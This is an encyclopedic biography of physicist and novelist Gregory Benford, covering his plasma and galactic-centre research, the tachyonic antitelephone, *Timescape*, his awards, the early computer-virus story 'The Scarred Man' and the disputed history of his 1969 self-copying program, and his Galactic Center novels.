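# Gregory Benford: plasma physicist and novelist of machine intelligence

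## Benford's careers in physics and in fiction

Gregory Benford (born 1941 in Mobile, Alabama) is an American physicist and science fiction writer. He taught at the University of California, Irvine, from 1971 to 2006 and is now a professor emeritus there. Most of his research concerns plasma, a gas that conducts electricity because intense heat or radiation has separated electrons from its atoms. He writes hard science fiction, in which the inventions are meant to be consistent with known science. His best-known books are *Timescape* (1980), in which physicists send a message into the past, and the six Galactic Center novels (1977–1995), in which self-reproducing machines dominate the galaxy. He has written about machine intelligence since a 1970 story about a self-copying program, and in 2015 he argued that people need not fear it.

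Benford's fiction started as a hobby. In 1954 he and his identical twin James, who also became a physicist, launched *Void*, a fanzine (an amateur magazine by and for science fiction fans). In his autobiographical essay for the reference entry *Benford, Gregory 1941- (Gregory Albert Benford, Sterling Blake)* (1997, updated 2008), Benford recalls the early issues as pale things run off on a hectograph, a gelatin copier. Ted White and Terry Carr later joined as co-editors. The twins, whose father was an army officer, were living in Germany when they helped organise that country's first science fiction convention in 1956, according to the profile *Gregory Benford* in *Locus*, the field's trade magazine. Benford's first sale, "Stand-In", appeared in the June 1965 issue of *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*. It took second place in a contest run by the magazine, according to *Benford,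 Gregory* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction.

By then he was halfway through a doctorate. He had been drawn to physics in high school in Dallas, when he happened to read *Atoms in the Family*, Laura Fermi's memoir of her husband Enrico. He took a BS at the University of Oklahoma in 1963, then an MS (1965) and a PhD (1967) at the University of California, San Diego. He began there as an experimenter in solid-state physics, studying how the spins of electrons and atomic nuclei relax at low temperatures. He was getting bored with experiments when a fellow student came upon a strange effect, so he changed supervisors and spent more than a year looking for a theory to explain it. His explanation earned him the degree in four years, first in his class. Thirty years later he noted that nobody could yet test it.

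From 1967 to 1971 he worked at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, a leading centre of fusion research, first as a fellow for two years and then as a research physicist. The self-copying program behind the 1970 story dates from this time. He came to doubt that any of the fusion machines then in favour would yield a practical power plant, and was more interested in a newer subject, beams of electrons moving at close to the speed of light. After disagreements with the leaders of the plasma theory group he left for Irvine, where he became an assistant professor in 1971, an associate professor in 1973 and a full professor in 1979. He built up a laboratory there for high-energy plasma experiments, but closed his experimental programme when money ran short in the early 1990s. Later that decade he and James returned to experiments on NASA grants, testing whether microwave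 beams from the ground could push very light sails in space.

His last change of field was into biology. In 2006 he and a co-investor bought fruit flies that breeders had selected for long life over decades. Benford said the flies lived three times as long as ordinary ones, and the two investors started companies to find the genes responsible. *Locus* lists him as founding one of these companies, Genescient. A corporate officer could not stay on the faculty, so he formally retired that year, but he kept his office and continued his research.

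### Electron beams and pulsars

One line of Benford's plasma work runs from a laboratory bench to dead stars, and it needs only a few ideas.

When some of a plasma's electrons move to one side, the positive charge they leave behind pulls them back. They overshoot and keep oscillating at a natural rate called the plasma frequency. This frequency is roughly 9 kHz times the square root of the number of electrons per cubic centimetre, so a million electrons per cubic centimetre gives 9 kHz × 1,000, or 9 MHz.

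A beam of electrons fired through this plasma at nearly the speed of light feeds energy into small ripples in the plasma. The ripples grow until the plasma is turbulent, full of patches of strong electric field that oscillate near the plasma frequency. These fields push the beam's electrons into bunches and shake them, which makes them radiate. Physicists describe speeds this high by the Lorentz factor, written γ, which rises from 1 without limit as a particle's speed approaches that of light. A γ of 10 means about 99.5% of light speed.

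The frequency of that radiation is much higher than 9 MHz, because relativity raises it twice. A beam electron runs into the oscillations so fast that, in its own frame of reference, they arrive at about γ times the plasma frequency, and it radiates at that higher rate. The electron is also rushing towards anyone standing ahead of the beam, so the Doppler effect multiplies the frequency by about γ again:

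emitted frequency ≈ γ² × plasma frequency = 10² × 9 MHz = 900 MHz

This is a rule of thumb. Kunzl, Lesch and Jessner, in *A current circuit model of pulsar radio emission* (2002), use the same γ² but divide the plasma frequency by the square root of γ to account for the electrons' relativistic increase in inertia. With their definition, the same numbers give about 280 MHz.

The bunching matters as much as the frequency. When N electrons radiate out of step, their total power is proportional to N. When they move together in a bunch smaller than the wavelength, their fields add up and the power is proportional to N². This is called coherent emission, and it makes a bunch of a million electrons radiate a million times as much power as the same electrons would out of step.

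The effect turned up in the laboratory before anyone applied it to the sky in this form. In experiments published between 1983 and 1994, several groups shot relativistic beams into plasma and measured extremely intense microwaves. Benford and James Weatherall worked out the theory in papers of 1991 and 1992, treating the radiation as the beam's collective scattering off strong turbulence. Kunzl and colleagues report that up to 30% of the beam's energy came out as radiation. They also quote Benford's scaling law for the smallest Lorentz factor that will do:

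γ(minimum) = 1 / (1 + 0.45 × log₁₀(beam density ÷ plasma density))

A beam as dense as the plasma hardly needs to be relativistic (the formula gives a γ of 1), whereas one a hundredth as dense needs a γ of 10. The formula fits only loosely with the work of Kunzl and colleagues, who put the required density for a beam with a γ of about 3 at a tenth of the plasma's. At that density, the formula gives a γ of only 1.8.

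Pulsars are the obvious place to look for such a process in nature. A pulsar is a spinning neutron star, the collapsed core of a larger star, whose radio beam sweeps past the Earth at each turn. Astronomers express the intensity of its radio waves as a brightness temperature, the temperature a hot body would need in order to glow as strongly at that frequency. For a typical pulsar at 400 MHz, Kunzl and colleagues arrive at roughly 10²³ degrees. By the usual estimate, electrons with a γ of 10 radiating out of step could reach about 10¹¹, a trillion times too little. (They dispute that this limit applies to pulsars, but they need coherence anyway, because the layer that emits seems to be thin.)

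Benford had been working on the problem since the 1970s, and published on beams in pulsars with Buschauer in 1977. Kunzl and colleagues placed his later mechanism 50 to 100 stellar radii above the surface. Slow electrons, with a γ of about 10, carry too little energy to power the emission for long. The paper's solution is an electrical circuit. In a torch, the electrons in the wire move slowly and have almost no kinetic energy, yet each one delivers the battery's full voltage to the bulb because the field keeps pushing it. The star's own electric field would likewise keep resupplying electrons with energy as they radiate. For one well-studied pulsar, PSR 0329+54, an emitting region about two stellar radii deep could account for the observed power.

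Later work has cast doubt on all beam models. Melrose, Rafat and Mastrano (2020), in *Pulsar radio emission mechanisms*, examined the three explanations with the most support since the 1970s, including beam-driven plasma emission, and found none of them tenable as the general mechanism. Their main objection is that the ripples grow too slowly. On the standard picture, the plasma around a pulsar streams outwards with a γ of 100 to 1,000, and its particles also move at relativistic speeds relative to one another. The familiar plasma oscillation does not exist in such a medium, and the waves that do exist travel at very nearly the speed of light, so few beams can drive them. Benford and Buschauer were among those who had already noticed the problem of slow growth in 1977.

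This objection applies to the first step of Benford's mechanism, since a beam cannot scatter off turbulence that never develops. But it depends on the standard picture of a dense, fast plasma, which Melrose and colleagues assume. Kunzl and colleagues reject that picture, partly because they think radio waves could not escape from such a plasma. The laboratory effect is real, but its role in pulsars is unproven and currently looks doubtful. No rival mechanism has been established either, and after fifty years of research, Melrose and colleagues still call the emission mechanism an enigma.

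### The tachyonic antitelephone

In 1969, Benford and David Book began a column in *Amazing Stories* about the science in science fiction. The next year, while Benford was at Livermore, they published "The Tachyonic Antitelephone" with William Newcomb in *Physical Review D*. A tachyon is a hypothetical particle that always travels faster than light, and an antitelephone would use tachyons to communicate with the past.

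The reason lies in how special relativity relates the clocks of observers in relative motion. Suppose one observer measures a time t and a distance x between two events. A second observer, moving at speed v in the same direction, measures the time between them as

t′ = γ × (t − vx/c²)

where c is the speed of light and γ is the Lorentz factor for v. If the two events are the sending and the arrival of an ordinary signal, x is never more than ct. The bracket then stays positive, and everyone agrees that the sending came first.

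Let the signal go at four times the speed of light, and let the second observer move at half the speed of light. After one second the signal has covered four light-seconds, so vx/c² is 0.5 × 4 = 2 seconds, and the bracket is 1 − 2 = −1. With γ at 1.15, the moving observer finds that the signal arrived 1.15 seconds before it left. (At exactly twice the speed of light the bracket is zero, and for this observer the sending and the arrival are simultaneous.)

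By itself, this is odd but harmless, since the moving observer can simply say that the particle went the other way. The problem arises when the receiver can reply. Suppose two stations, A and B, set their clocks to zero as they pass and then separate at half the speed of light. When A's clock shows 49 seconds, A sends a question at four times the speed of light. By A's reckoning, it reaches B seven seconds later, 28 light-seconds away, when B's clock, which runs slow from A's point of view, shows about 48.5 seconds. B answers at once, also at four times the speed of light as measured by B. Either station can equally be treated as at rest, so the same arithmetic applies on the way back, and the answer reaches A when A's clock shows 48 seconds, one second before A sends the question.

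A could now decide not to ask. If tachyons exist and people can use them to send messages, then either relativity's assumption that all observers have equal standing is wrong, or an effect can come before its cause.

### *Timescape*

Benford kept thinking about that "if". An Australian cosmic-ray experiment, which he dates to 1972, reported a particle moving at more than twice the speed of light. Nobody has confirmed the result, but in the autobiographical essay he describes asking himself what physicists would do if one like it held up. He thought they would first test the idea and its paradoxes, one step at a time, rather than build a time machine, and he tried to write the book in that spirit. He had already tried the subject in two short stories, in 1970 and 1975. The novel took four more years, and the book credits his sister-in-law, Hilary Foister Benford, with a significant contribution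 to the manuscript.

*Timescape* alternates between two laboratories. One is in Cambridge, England, in 1998, when algal blooms are poisoning the oceans and the food supply is starting to fail. A physicist there named John Renfrew aims a beam of tachyons at the point in space that the Earth occupied in 1962. The other is in La Jolla, California, in 1962, where a young physicist named Gordon Bernstein finds noise in an experiment on indium antimonide, a semiconductor. The noise comes in bursts that form Morse code.

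The Cambridge group faces the problem of stations A and B on a larger scale. If its warning works completely, the disaster never happens and nobody in 1998 has a reason to send the warning. The group therefore sends only fragments, enough to start people in the 1960s working on the blooms but too little, it hopes, to let them solve the problem. The senders learn from a note left in a bank deposit box in La Jolla that the message has arrived, but the blooms keep spreading. Benford resolves the paradox by splitting history. Bernstein's published results lead a schoolboy to the Texas School Book Depository on 22 November 1963, where he spoils Lee Harvey Oswald's aim, and President Kennedy survives. The novel's 1960s then lead to a different future, while Renfrew keeps transmitting from the old one until his generator fails.

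Most of the book is about research as a job. Bernstein's superior wants him to drop the noise and finish the experiment he has funding for. An astronomer goes to the newspapers with a theory about extraterrestrials. Bernstein loses a promotion over the affair, and his student fails an examination. Ordinary checking rescues him when a laboratory at Columbia University picks up the same signal and a biologist follows the hints in the message and grows the bloom under controlled conditions. Benford knew the settings from his time as a graduate student in La Jolla and as a visiting fellow in Cambridge in 1976, and he and his twin appear briefly in the novel as new students. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction ranks the book among the best descriptions of scientists at work in all fiction. The critic Susan Stone-Blackburn, quoted in MIT's *Gregory Benford (1941- )*, called it "a genuine marriage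 of science and literature." Benford had expected so dense a book to have a marginal audience, but by 1997 it had more than a million copies in print.

### Awards

Benford has won two Nebula Awards, which are voted on by members of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of America (SFWA). The first was for the novelette "If the Stars Are Gods", written with Gordon Eklund and published in an anthology edited by his old *Void* colleague Terry Carr. Biographies give different years for this award because SFWA dates Nebulas by year of publication but presents them the following spring. According to SFWA's *1974 Nebula Awards*, the ceremony was on 26 April 1975. Benford and Eklund attended the West Coast banquet in Berkeley.

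Benford's second Nebula was for *Timescape*, which won best novel on 25 April 1981 over nominees including Gene Wolfe's *The Shadow of the Torturer*. SFWA's *1980 Nebula Awards* lists Benford as the sole author. The novel also won the British Science Fiction Association Award, the John W. Campbell Memorial Award and Australia's Ditmar Award for international fiction.

Some biographies credit Benford with far more awards than he won. University of Alabama Libraries' *Benford, Gregory Albert, 1941-* lists "4 Hugo Awards; 12 Nebula Awards" among his honours, but these are almost certainly counts of nominations. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Gregory Benford* lists four Hugo nominations with no wins and thirteen Nebula nominations with two wins. He had twelve Nebula nominations before "Dark Heaven" (2007) received the thirteenth.

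| Award and category | Nominated works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Nebula, novel | *In the Ocean of Night*; *Timescape*; *Against Infinity*; *Great Sky River* | *Timescape* |
| Nebula, novella | "Swarmer, Skimmer"; "Newton Sleep"; "Soon Comes Night"; "Dark Heaven" | none |
| Nebula, novelette | "Deeper Than the Darkness"; "If the Stars Are Gods"; "Matter's End" | "If the Stars Are Gods" |
| Nebula, short story | "White Creatures"; "Doing Lennon" | none |
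| Hugo, novella | "A Snark in the Night"; "Immersion" | none |
| Hugo, short story | "Deeper Than the Darkness"; "Doing Lennon" | none |

"Deeper Than the Darkness" appears twice because the two awards classed it differently; it was on the 1970 Hugo ballot as a short story. Benford also holds three career awards, including the Robert A. Heinlein Award, given for hard science fiction that inspires space exploration. The Los Angeles Science Fantasy Society gave him another, the Forry Award for lifetime achievement, in 2016.

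## "The Scarred Man" and the self-copying program of 1969

Benford wrote the short story "The Scarred Man" in 1969, and *Venture* magazine published it in May 1970. *The Scarred Man Returns* reprints it with an afterword from November 1999, in which Benford says he kept the story partly "to show how badly one can write and still get a start". The story is known for a program called VIRUS, which copies itself from one computer to another by telephone. Benford says he had already written a simpler program of this kind at Livermore.

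### How VIRUS spreads

The narrator, on a skiing holiday in Antarctica, hears from a gambler in a smugglers' bar about a scarred man named Sapiro. In the 1990s Sapiro worked for International Computational Syndicate (ICS), a combine owned mainly by IBM. Computers had taken over routine office work and were starting to make simple executive decisions, and Sapiro expected to spend the rest of his life racing to stay ahead of them. He decided to make money from them instead. His brother-in-law Garner, a mathematician at the company, had found that a program could wait for a random interval, run for five or ten seconds in the middle of someone else's job, and charge the time to that customer's account.

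On one or two computers the theft would be too small to justify the risk, so Sapiro makes the program spread:

1. The computer dials a seven-digit telephone number at random, about once every 20 minutes.
2. If a person answers, it hangs up. Computers answer with a special signal, which it can recognise.
3. When it reaches a computer of its own type, it sends a copy of the program, with an instruction to charge the work to whichever account is in use.
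4. The second computer starts dialling too, while the first carries on.

Programmers notice that standard jobs are taking longer, but the delays are random, so they blame faulty hardware. By then Sapiro and Garner have resigned and set up as consultants. They do the first repair free and charge enormous fees for the rest. Their cure, VACCINE, cancels the program, while hired assistants spend hours on fake work to make the job look difficult. Sooner or later an untreated computer phones a cured one and passes the program on again, so the customers keep coming. Eventually Garner sells the secret to ICS, whose agents catch up with Sapiro in the bar's back room. The narrator's last words, "I was free", imply that he is Garner.

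The story gives enough figures for a rough model of the spread. The model is a reconstruction and does not appear in the story. One call every 20 minutes is 72 calls a day, and seven digits allow ten million numbers. If N computers are of the right type and I of them already have the program, then

new infections per day = 72 × I × (N − I) ÷ 10,000,000

Starting from a single computer, the program reaches half of them after

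t = 10,000,000 × ln(N − 1) ÷ (72 × N) days

where ln is the natural logarithm. Garner estimates five months for half the ICS computers in North America. Setting t to 150 days gives an N of about 8,400. The first computer would need about 1,190 calls on average, or 16 to 17 days, to find a second. Early on, the infected number would double every 11 or 12 days, a little faster than that wait suggests, because computers reached early start dialling at once.

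At the halfway point, 4,200 computers would be making some 300,000 calls a day, nearly all of them to people or dead lines. Nobody in the story notices this. A freshly cured computer would catch the program again after about a month, which suits the consultants' business. (The model takes the seven digits literally. In reality they cover only one telephone area, and reaching all of North America would take area codes as well.)

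The narrator compares the program to wind-up toys. As a boy he had hoped to build an army of them, each winding up the next, but no toy could pass on as much energy as it received, so they would all run down. VIRUS keeps going because each new computer supplies more computing time, at somebody else's expense.

In the afterword, Benford explicitly compares self-copying code to living things. Code that copies itself will come to outnumber code that does not. People delete the copies they find, so evolution favours code that hides, and code that runs on other people's computing time can keep multiplying at no cost to its author. The analogy is incomplete in the story because natural selection also needs variation, and every copy of VIRUS is the same, so the population can grow but cannot adapt. Benford's Galactic Center novels later added the variation.

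### The program at Livermore

In his afterword, Benford describes how he got the idea. He was writing plasma simulations in Fortran, a programming language for scientific work, and researchers who exchanged programs sometimes passed on "bad code" by accident. He wondered whether someone could do this deliberately, so he wrote a few lines that told the computer to attach them to programs on their way to a particular terminal. Within hours the lines appeared in other programs. By the next day they had spread to a lot of unrelated code, and he sent a message telling people which lines to look for.

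Benford has told the story at least twice since, first in his 2011 essay *Catch Me If You Can* in Communications of the ACM. The other version is a reader's comment signed with his name under *The Net Before the Net* (2013), Jo Walton's Reactor review of a John Brunner novel. These two accounts and the original differ on some basic points.

| | Afterword, 1999 | Essay, 2011 | Comment, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
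| Network | Livermore's own system, then ARPANET to Los Alamos | ARPANET | "DARPAnet" |
| What the code did | Attached itself to programs bound for one terminal | The same | Added a tag to every later email from an infected machine |
| Whom he warned | Users, and the staff of the main computer | The staff of the main computer, in a memo | The Defense Department's research agency, which "ignored me" |

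The essay is largely a shortened version of the afterword, so it hardly counts as a separate recollection. Benford wrote in 1999 that the second-best-selling antivirus product of the previous year was called Vaccine, and in 2011 he wrote the same about 2010. He also reused a sentence about the "big, central computers" that carried Livermore's internal messages, but replaced the internal system with ARPANET.

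ARPANET, the Defense Department's research network, cannot have carried the program in the way he describes. On 5 December 1969 it linked four sites: UCLA, the Stanford Research Institute, UC Santa Barbara and the University of Utah, according to Scientific American's *Early sketch of ARPANET's first four nodes* (2009). *Quarterly Technical Report No. 6* (1970), from Bolt Beranek and Newman, the contractor that built the network, lists MIT, Rand, SDC and Harvard as the sites added in the quarter when "The Scarred Man" appeared. Heart's *Interface Message Processors for the ARPA Computer Network* (1973) records that Livermore received the machine connecting it to the network between July and September 1973. Benford had left for Irvine two years earlier.

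Los Alamos took even longer to join the ARPANET. Neigus and Feinler (1973), in *Host Status*, listed one Livermore computer in December 1973 but none at Los Alamos, even among the sites due to join later. The *MIT/Stanford Host Table* (1980) listed three at Livermore and none at Los Alamos. Los Alamos National Laboratory's timeline, *History of LANL Computing*, has an entry called "ARPANET at the Gates" under 1983. Both laboratories ran Control Data 6600 computers in the late 1960s, so a Fortran program could have travelled between them on tape or punched cards, but this is a guess and Benford does not mention it.

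The Livermore half of the afterword is better supported. *Octopus* (Mendicino, 1972), a talk given in late 1970, describes the laboratory's own network of the same name. About 350 teletypewriters could reach any of the large computers, and users could move files between computers through a shared store. Everything was on one site under one administration, with no outside telephone lines. Parts of this system were already running in 1969, and a program that spread by attaching itself to other people's files would have had plenty of them available.

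It is harder to say whether Octopus would have let it. Fletcher (1973) explained in *The Octopus Computer Network* that the operating system checked every request from a user's program and looked only for files that the user owned, shared by consent or could find in a public list. Such rules do not stop a virus that spreads by sharing, because an infected program accepted from a colleague runs with the recipient's permissions and can alter the recipient's other programs. But only privileged system programs directed messages around the network, so under the 1973 rules a few lines of ordinary Fortran could not have tampered with other people's transmissions on the way to a terminal. The rules of 1969 may have been looser, or Benford may have simplified his account.

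Fletcher, who led the group that wrote much of the network's software, added that Livermore's system programmers were generally "puzzled" by talk of a serious security problem. If Benford's warning reached them, it seems to have made little impression. (In November 1988 a self-copying program did hit Livermore, along with at least eight major universities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Bug Invades Systems Throughout U.S* (1988).)

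The memo would be the best evidence, but no copy seems to have been published, and no colleague's account has been found. Retellings such as the one on the fan news site File 770 rely on Benford's word. Most likely, he did try something of the sort on Octopus, and over the next thirty years came to misremember it as involving ARPANET. The story is consistent with this, since its computers find each other by telephone and it never mentions a network like ARPANET. But the story is only proof that he had the idea by early 1970, not that he ran the program.

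### Who was first

In a 2013 comment, Benford claimed both "the first virus and the term", but the idea of a self-copying machine is older than either. The mathematician John von Neumann worked it out in the 1940s, and his *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* came out posthumously in 1966. His machine has one part that builds whatever a set of instructions describes and another that copies the instructions. When given instructions for building itself, it produces a second machine with its own copy of them. Von Neumann wanted to know what reproduction requires in principle. The idea of a program that hides in other people's programs and uses their computing time came later.

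Until at least 2019, the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s earliest example of "virus" in the computing sense came from David Gerrold's novel *When HARLIE Was One* (1972). Mullins (2019) pointed out in *Antedating "virus" of the computer type* that Benford had used the word two years before Gerrold, though only as the program's name, VIRUS. Benford's story never calls the program "a virus". Gerrold's program is also named VIRUS and dials numbers at random, and it too has a matching program called VACCINE. In one passage, Gerrold's VIRUS erases itself from each computer as it moves to the next, so it travels without multiplying.

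So many shared details are unlikely to be a coincidence, and Benford's afterword says that Gerrold picked up the idea from "The Scarred Man". But in the preface to the novel's 2014 edition, quoted in 3OHA's *Malware in 1970s science fiction* (2022), Gerrold recalls hearing of both VIRUS and VACCINE from a programmer, as a joke, in the late summer of 1968. If he has the year right, the names were in circulation before Benford's experiment, and Benford may have heard them too. But Gerrold was looking back 46 years, so his date is no more reliable than Benford's. One of Gerrold's characters mentions a science fiction writer who wrote a story about the VIRUS program, and adds that the program was much older. That line may not be from 1972, because Gerrold revised the book in 1988, as McCandlish (2019) noted in *Antedating "virus" of the computer type*.

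Benford has the best claim to the first story about a computer virus. No earlier one has turned up, and some readers remembered his long before he began to press the point. In *Re: Articles on Adelman* (1994), a mailing-list message, someone recalled a Benford story about a virus in an Antarctic town, but named the wrong magazine and dated the story three or four years too late.

Its influence is less certain. John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) gave computing the word "worm", for a program that spreads through a network by itself. Brunner had the tapeworm in mind. His programs have a head followed by a chain of code segments that act on databases and other systems, as The Daily Omnivore's *The Shockwave Rider* (2012) explains. Benford says he told Brunner about his experiment in London in 1969. Black Gate's *Disasterville U.S.A* (2017) also names a conversation with Benford as one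 of the novel's inspirations, but it appeared four years after his comment and may repeat it.

The earliest well-documented program to spread across a network is Creeper, which Bob Thomas wrote in 1971, according to the study notes *Creeper virus*. It moved around ARPANET and displayed a message daring users to catch it. Another program, Reaper, removed it. Benford's 2011 essay says that Creeper surfaced at Livermore, which was not yet on the network. This detail is probably a slip, since his wording is close to that of May (2010) in *Electronic Pathogens*, who does not mention Livermore. If Benford's own program ran in 1969, it came before Creeper, but Creeper is documented by more than its author's memory.

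Fred Cohen made viruses a subject of research in the 1980s. He was a graduate student of Leonard Adleman (whom Benford's afterword calls "Ken Adelman") at the University of Southern California. Cohen tested viruses on working computers and defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by altering them to include a possibly modified copy of itself. He also proved that no program can identify every virus without error. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector calls it harmless. The detector would be wrong about this program whichever answer it gave.

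### Stuxnet

Benford wrote in the afterword that viruses were not a legacy he wanted to claim, and compared himself to the makers of spray-paint cans. By 2011 he had a more serious example than vandalism in Stuxnet, a program that reprogrammed the industrial controllers at Iran's Natanz nuclear enrichment plant so that centrifuges spun too fast and flew apart, and hid the changes. Benford's essay calls it "a smart virus with a grudge" and even "self-aware", but nothing he describes supports the second phrase. Stuxnet was following its programmers' instructions when it checked which computer it had reached and changed form on a schedule, and Benford himself says that much of the code was standard and poorly concealed.

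Benford expected governments to improve on Stuxnet and use similar code against power grids, and companies then to adopt the methods against their rivals. He thought sabotage would become more tempting as more systems were connected. He also expected cities to track people through street cameras and the chips in their phones, and thought people would have to keep defending themselves against surveillance, much as they already did against viruses.

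## The galactic centre in his research and his novels

In 1984 Benford gave a talk on galactic jets at the University of California, Los Angeles. His host, the radio astronomer Mark Morris, showed him a new map of the centre of our galaxy and challenged him to explain it. The map showed a curved structure more than a hundred light years long, made of fibres about a light year wide. Benford asked whether it was a joke. In *Life at Galactic Center*, an essay for the August 1995 issue of *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, he recalls thinking that the structure looked artificial.

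Benford's novel *In the Ocean of Night* (1977) introduced a galaxy dominated by machine life. While working on its sequel, he decided that the galactic centre was the obvious place for the machines to go because of its enormous supply of energy. For the next ten years he both researched the galactic centre and wrote fiction about it.

### A cloud as a battery

The fibres shine because electrons spiral around magnetic field lines at nearly the speed of light and give off radio waves, known as synchrotron radiation. Astronomers had to explain where the electrons got their energy and why they stayed in such thin lines. Some proposed loops of magnetic field thrown out from the galactic centre. Others suggested cosmic strings, hypothetical fractures in space-time left over from the early universe, but strings should move at nearly the speed of light and the fibres do not. Benford thought of neon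 lights, in which a current makes the gas in a narrow tube glow. He published "An Electrodynamic Model of the Galactic Center" in the *Astrophysical Journal* in 1988 and a short conference version, "Electrodynamics at Galactic Center", in 1989.

The current needs a battery, and Benford found one in the giant gas clouds that move against the galaxy's general rotation. Ultraviolet light from nearby stars strips electrons from some of a cloud's atoms, so the cloud conducts electricity slightly. As it crosses a magnetic field, the field pushes positive and negative charges in opposite directions, much as in a dynamo, and a voltage builds up. For a cloud moving at right angles to the field,

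electric field = speed × magnetic field

Benford assumed a magnetic field of one milligauss, about a five-hundredth of the Earth's but very strong for interstellar space. In a cloud moving at 100 kilometres per second, this gives an electric field of 100,000 m/s × 10⁻⁷ tesla = 0.01 volts per metre. Over a light year, or 9.5 × 10¹⁵ metres, that adds up to about 10¹⁴ volts. In his paper, Benford used a length of 100 light years and calculated about 10¹⁶ volts.

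This is far more than the electrons need. According to *The Effects of Cosmic Ray Protons on Galactic Nonthermal Filaments* (Richter-Addo, Habegger and colleagues, 2026), they must have Lorentz factors of a few thousand to radiate at the observed frequencies. Reaching a Lorentz factor of 3,000 takes about 1.5 billion volts. In a field of 0.01 volts per metre, an electron that hit nothing would reach that energy after travelling 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

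In practice the current meets resistance, and the model depends on this. The current starts at the edge of the cloud, passes onto the straighter field lines outside and follows them around a circuit some 330 light years long. On the way it stirs up turbulence in the plasma, which scatters the electrons and so acts as a resistance. The energy lost there heats the gas and accelerates some of the electrons. The current's own magnetic field wraps around it and squeezes it into thin strands. Bicknell and Li, in *Filaments in the Galactic Center* (2001), give Benford's figure for the radius of a strand as about 10,000 kilometres, so every visible filament would be a bundle of many strands. Benford could not say where the circuit closed, but he thought the current might return through the plane of the galaxy.

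He predicted that the heat would follow the densest parts of the clouds, that the magnetic field would run along the filaments, that neighbouring filaments might twist around each other, and that some would flare up for years at a time. He also had some circumstantial evidence, since all three of the bright filament systems then known within about 100 light years of the centre lay close to clouds moving the wrong way.

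### The model since 1988

In a 1995 essay, Benford wrote that his theory seemed to be "the only theory left standing" and also that it was "quite possibly completely wrong". Morris had kept mapping the region and had seen nothing brighten or dim. But radio astronomers had found a filament with two kinks, which they called the Snake, and this pleased Benford because a current-carrying strand ought to buckle. When the magnetic field wrapped around the strand becomes about as strong as the field along it, the strand starts to writhe like a loose garden hose. He worked this out for the Snake in a 1997 paper.

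Bicknell and Li agreed with Benford that the Snake's kinks come from buckling, but not that an electric current causes it. In their own model, a rotating cloud twists one end of a magnetic tube until it kinks, as a rubber band does. They objected that Benford did not explain how the current could reach the kinks without first losing its energy. Their main objection was that he assumed a magnetic field of about a milligauss. Measurements of how the gas around the Snake rotates the polarization of radio waves had given only about 7 microgauss, some 140 times less.

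A field that weak would still supply enough voltage. But a circuit's power depends on the square of its voltage, so the power would fall by a factor of about 20,000 if the resistance stayed the same. Benford also relied on the strong surrounding field to hold the strands steady. Bicknell and Li allowed that the low figure might apply only near the Snake, and there were arguments for a strong field elsewhere. Later work has made a strong field throughout the region less likely. Yusef-Zadeh, Arendt and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Properties of the Population of the Galactic Center Filaments*, estimated average fields of 100 to 400 microgauss inside the filaments, assuming the particles and the field hold similar amounts of energy. They also inferred that the field is weak in most of the space between the filaments.

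There are also many more filaments to explain. *A Catalog of Filaments in the Central Molecular Zone* (2025) draws on a sample of thousands, many with no obvious source of power nearby. The Snake's bent shape may have a simpler explanation. In *G359.13142-0.20005*, Yusef-Zadeh, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported a compact source of radio waves and X-rays at its larger kink, and argued that a fast-moving object, probably a pulsar, had bent the filament by running into it at 500 to 1,000 kilometres per second.

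Nobody has established what produces the filaments in general. Wang (2026), in *X-ray thread/Nonthermal Radio Filament associations*, favours magnetic reconnection for some of them, a process in which opposing field lines break, rejoin and release their energy as heat. Confirming this would require proof that the X-rays come from hot gas, which is still lacking. For other filaments, Wang suggests that particles from a pulsar drive electric currents along the field lines, and that these currents help to squeeze the plasma into narrow tubes. Benford's model also involves currents, but a cloud drives them instead of a pulsar. His model has dropped out of the discussion. Neither Richter-Addo and colleagues nor the 2024 paper on the Snake lists it among the proposed explanations, and the evidence for a weak field is a good reason to omit it.

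### Walmsley, the Bishops and the Mantis

The hero of *In the Ocean of Night* is Nigel Walmsley, a cranky British astronaut. Over a few encounters in our solar system, beginning in the late twentieth century, he discovers that computer-based life seems to dominate the galaxy. These "evolved adding machines", as Walmsley calls them, have succeeded the alien societies that arose naturally. In *Across the Sea of Suns* (1984) he learns that organic life and self-reproducing machines are at war far beyond the solar system, and that the machines are winning.

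*Great Sky River* (1987) jumps thousands of years ahead to a planet called Snowglade, where the machines, known as mechs, have destroyed the humans' citadel in an event the survivors call the Calamity. About two hundred members of one clan, Family Bishop, are still alive and on the run, according to EBSCO's *The Great Sky River Trilogy by Gregory Benford*. The new hero, Killeen, is one of them. *Tides of Light* (1989) and *Furious Gulf* (1994) take the Bishops towards the black hole at the centre of the galaxy. Later in *Furious Gulf* they enter the "esty", a refuge made of space-time so compressed that it resembles matter. *Sailing Bright Eternity* (1995) continues the story there. Walmsley, now hundreds of years old, is also in the esty, acting as a go-between for the advanced aliens who built it.

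The Bishops carry their dead ancestors in their minds. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes these ancestors as talkative but incomplete versions of people, stored electronically. This brings the humans in the novels slightly closer to the mechs' kind of existence. It also helps them, because they are hunted and have no libraries but can still consult their elders.

The mech that readers get to know best is the Mantis, a composite mind that Benford calls an anthology intelligence. According to West, in *The Galactic Center Companion by Gregory Benford*, it tries to understand organic life by making grotesque works of art out of living people. It returns in the novella "A Hunger for the Infinite" (1999), parts of which Benford tells from a machine's point of view. West liked this attempt to imagine minds that, unlike people, do not think linearly, and the awkward ways the two kinds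 try to communicate. Benford says that one theme emerged slowly over the series: intelligence depends on its substrate, the physical material in which it runs, so a machine could be intelligent but would have its own style of thinking.

### Grazers and predators

His research supplied the setting for his novels about the galactic centre. In his model of the filaments, the clouds slow down as they drive the current, so they fall inwards and feed the black hole. The falling gas collects in a disk, which friction heats until it gives off intense radiation. But Benford calculated that the black hole should put far more energy into its jets than astronomers could see in the one weak jet they observed. The obvious explanation was that the process is weaker than he had assumed, but his essay also offers a science fiction writer's answer, that something is intercepting the energy.

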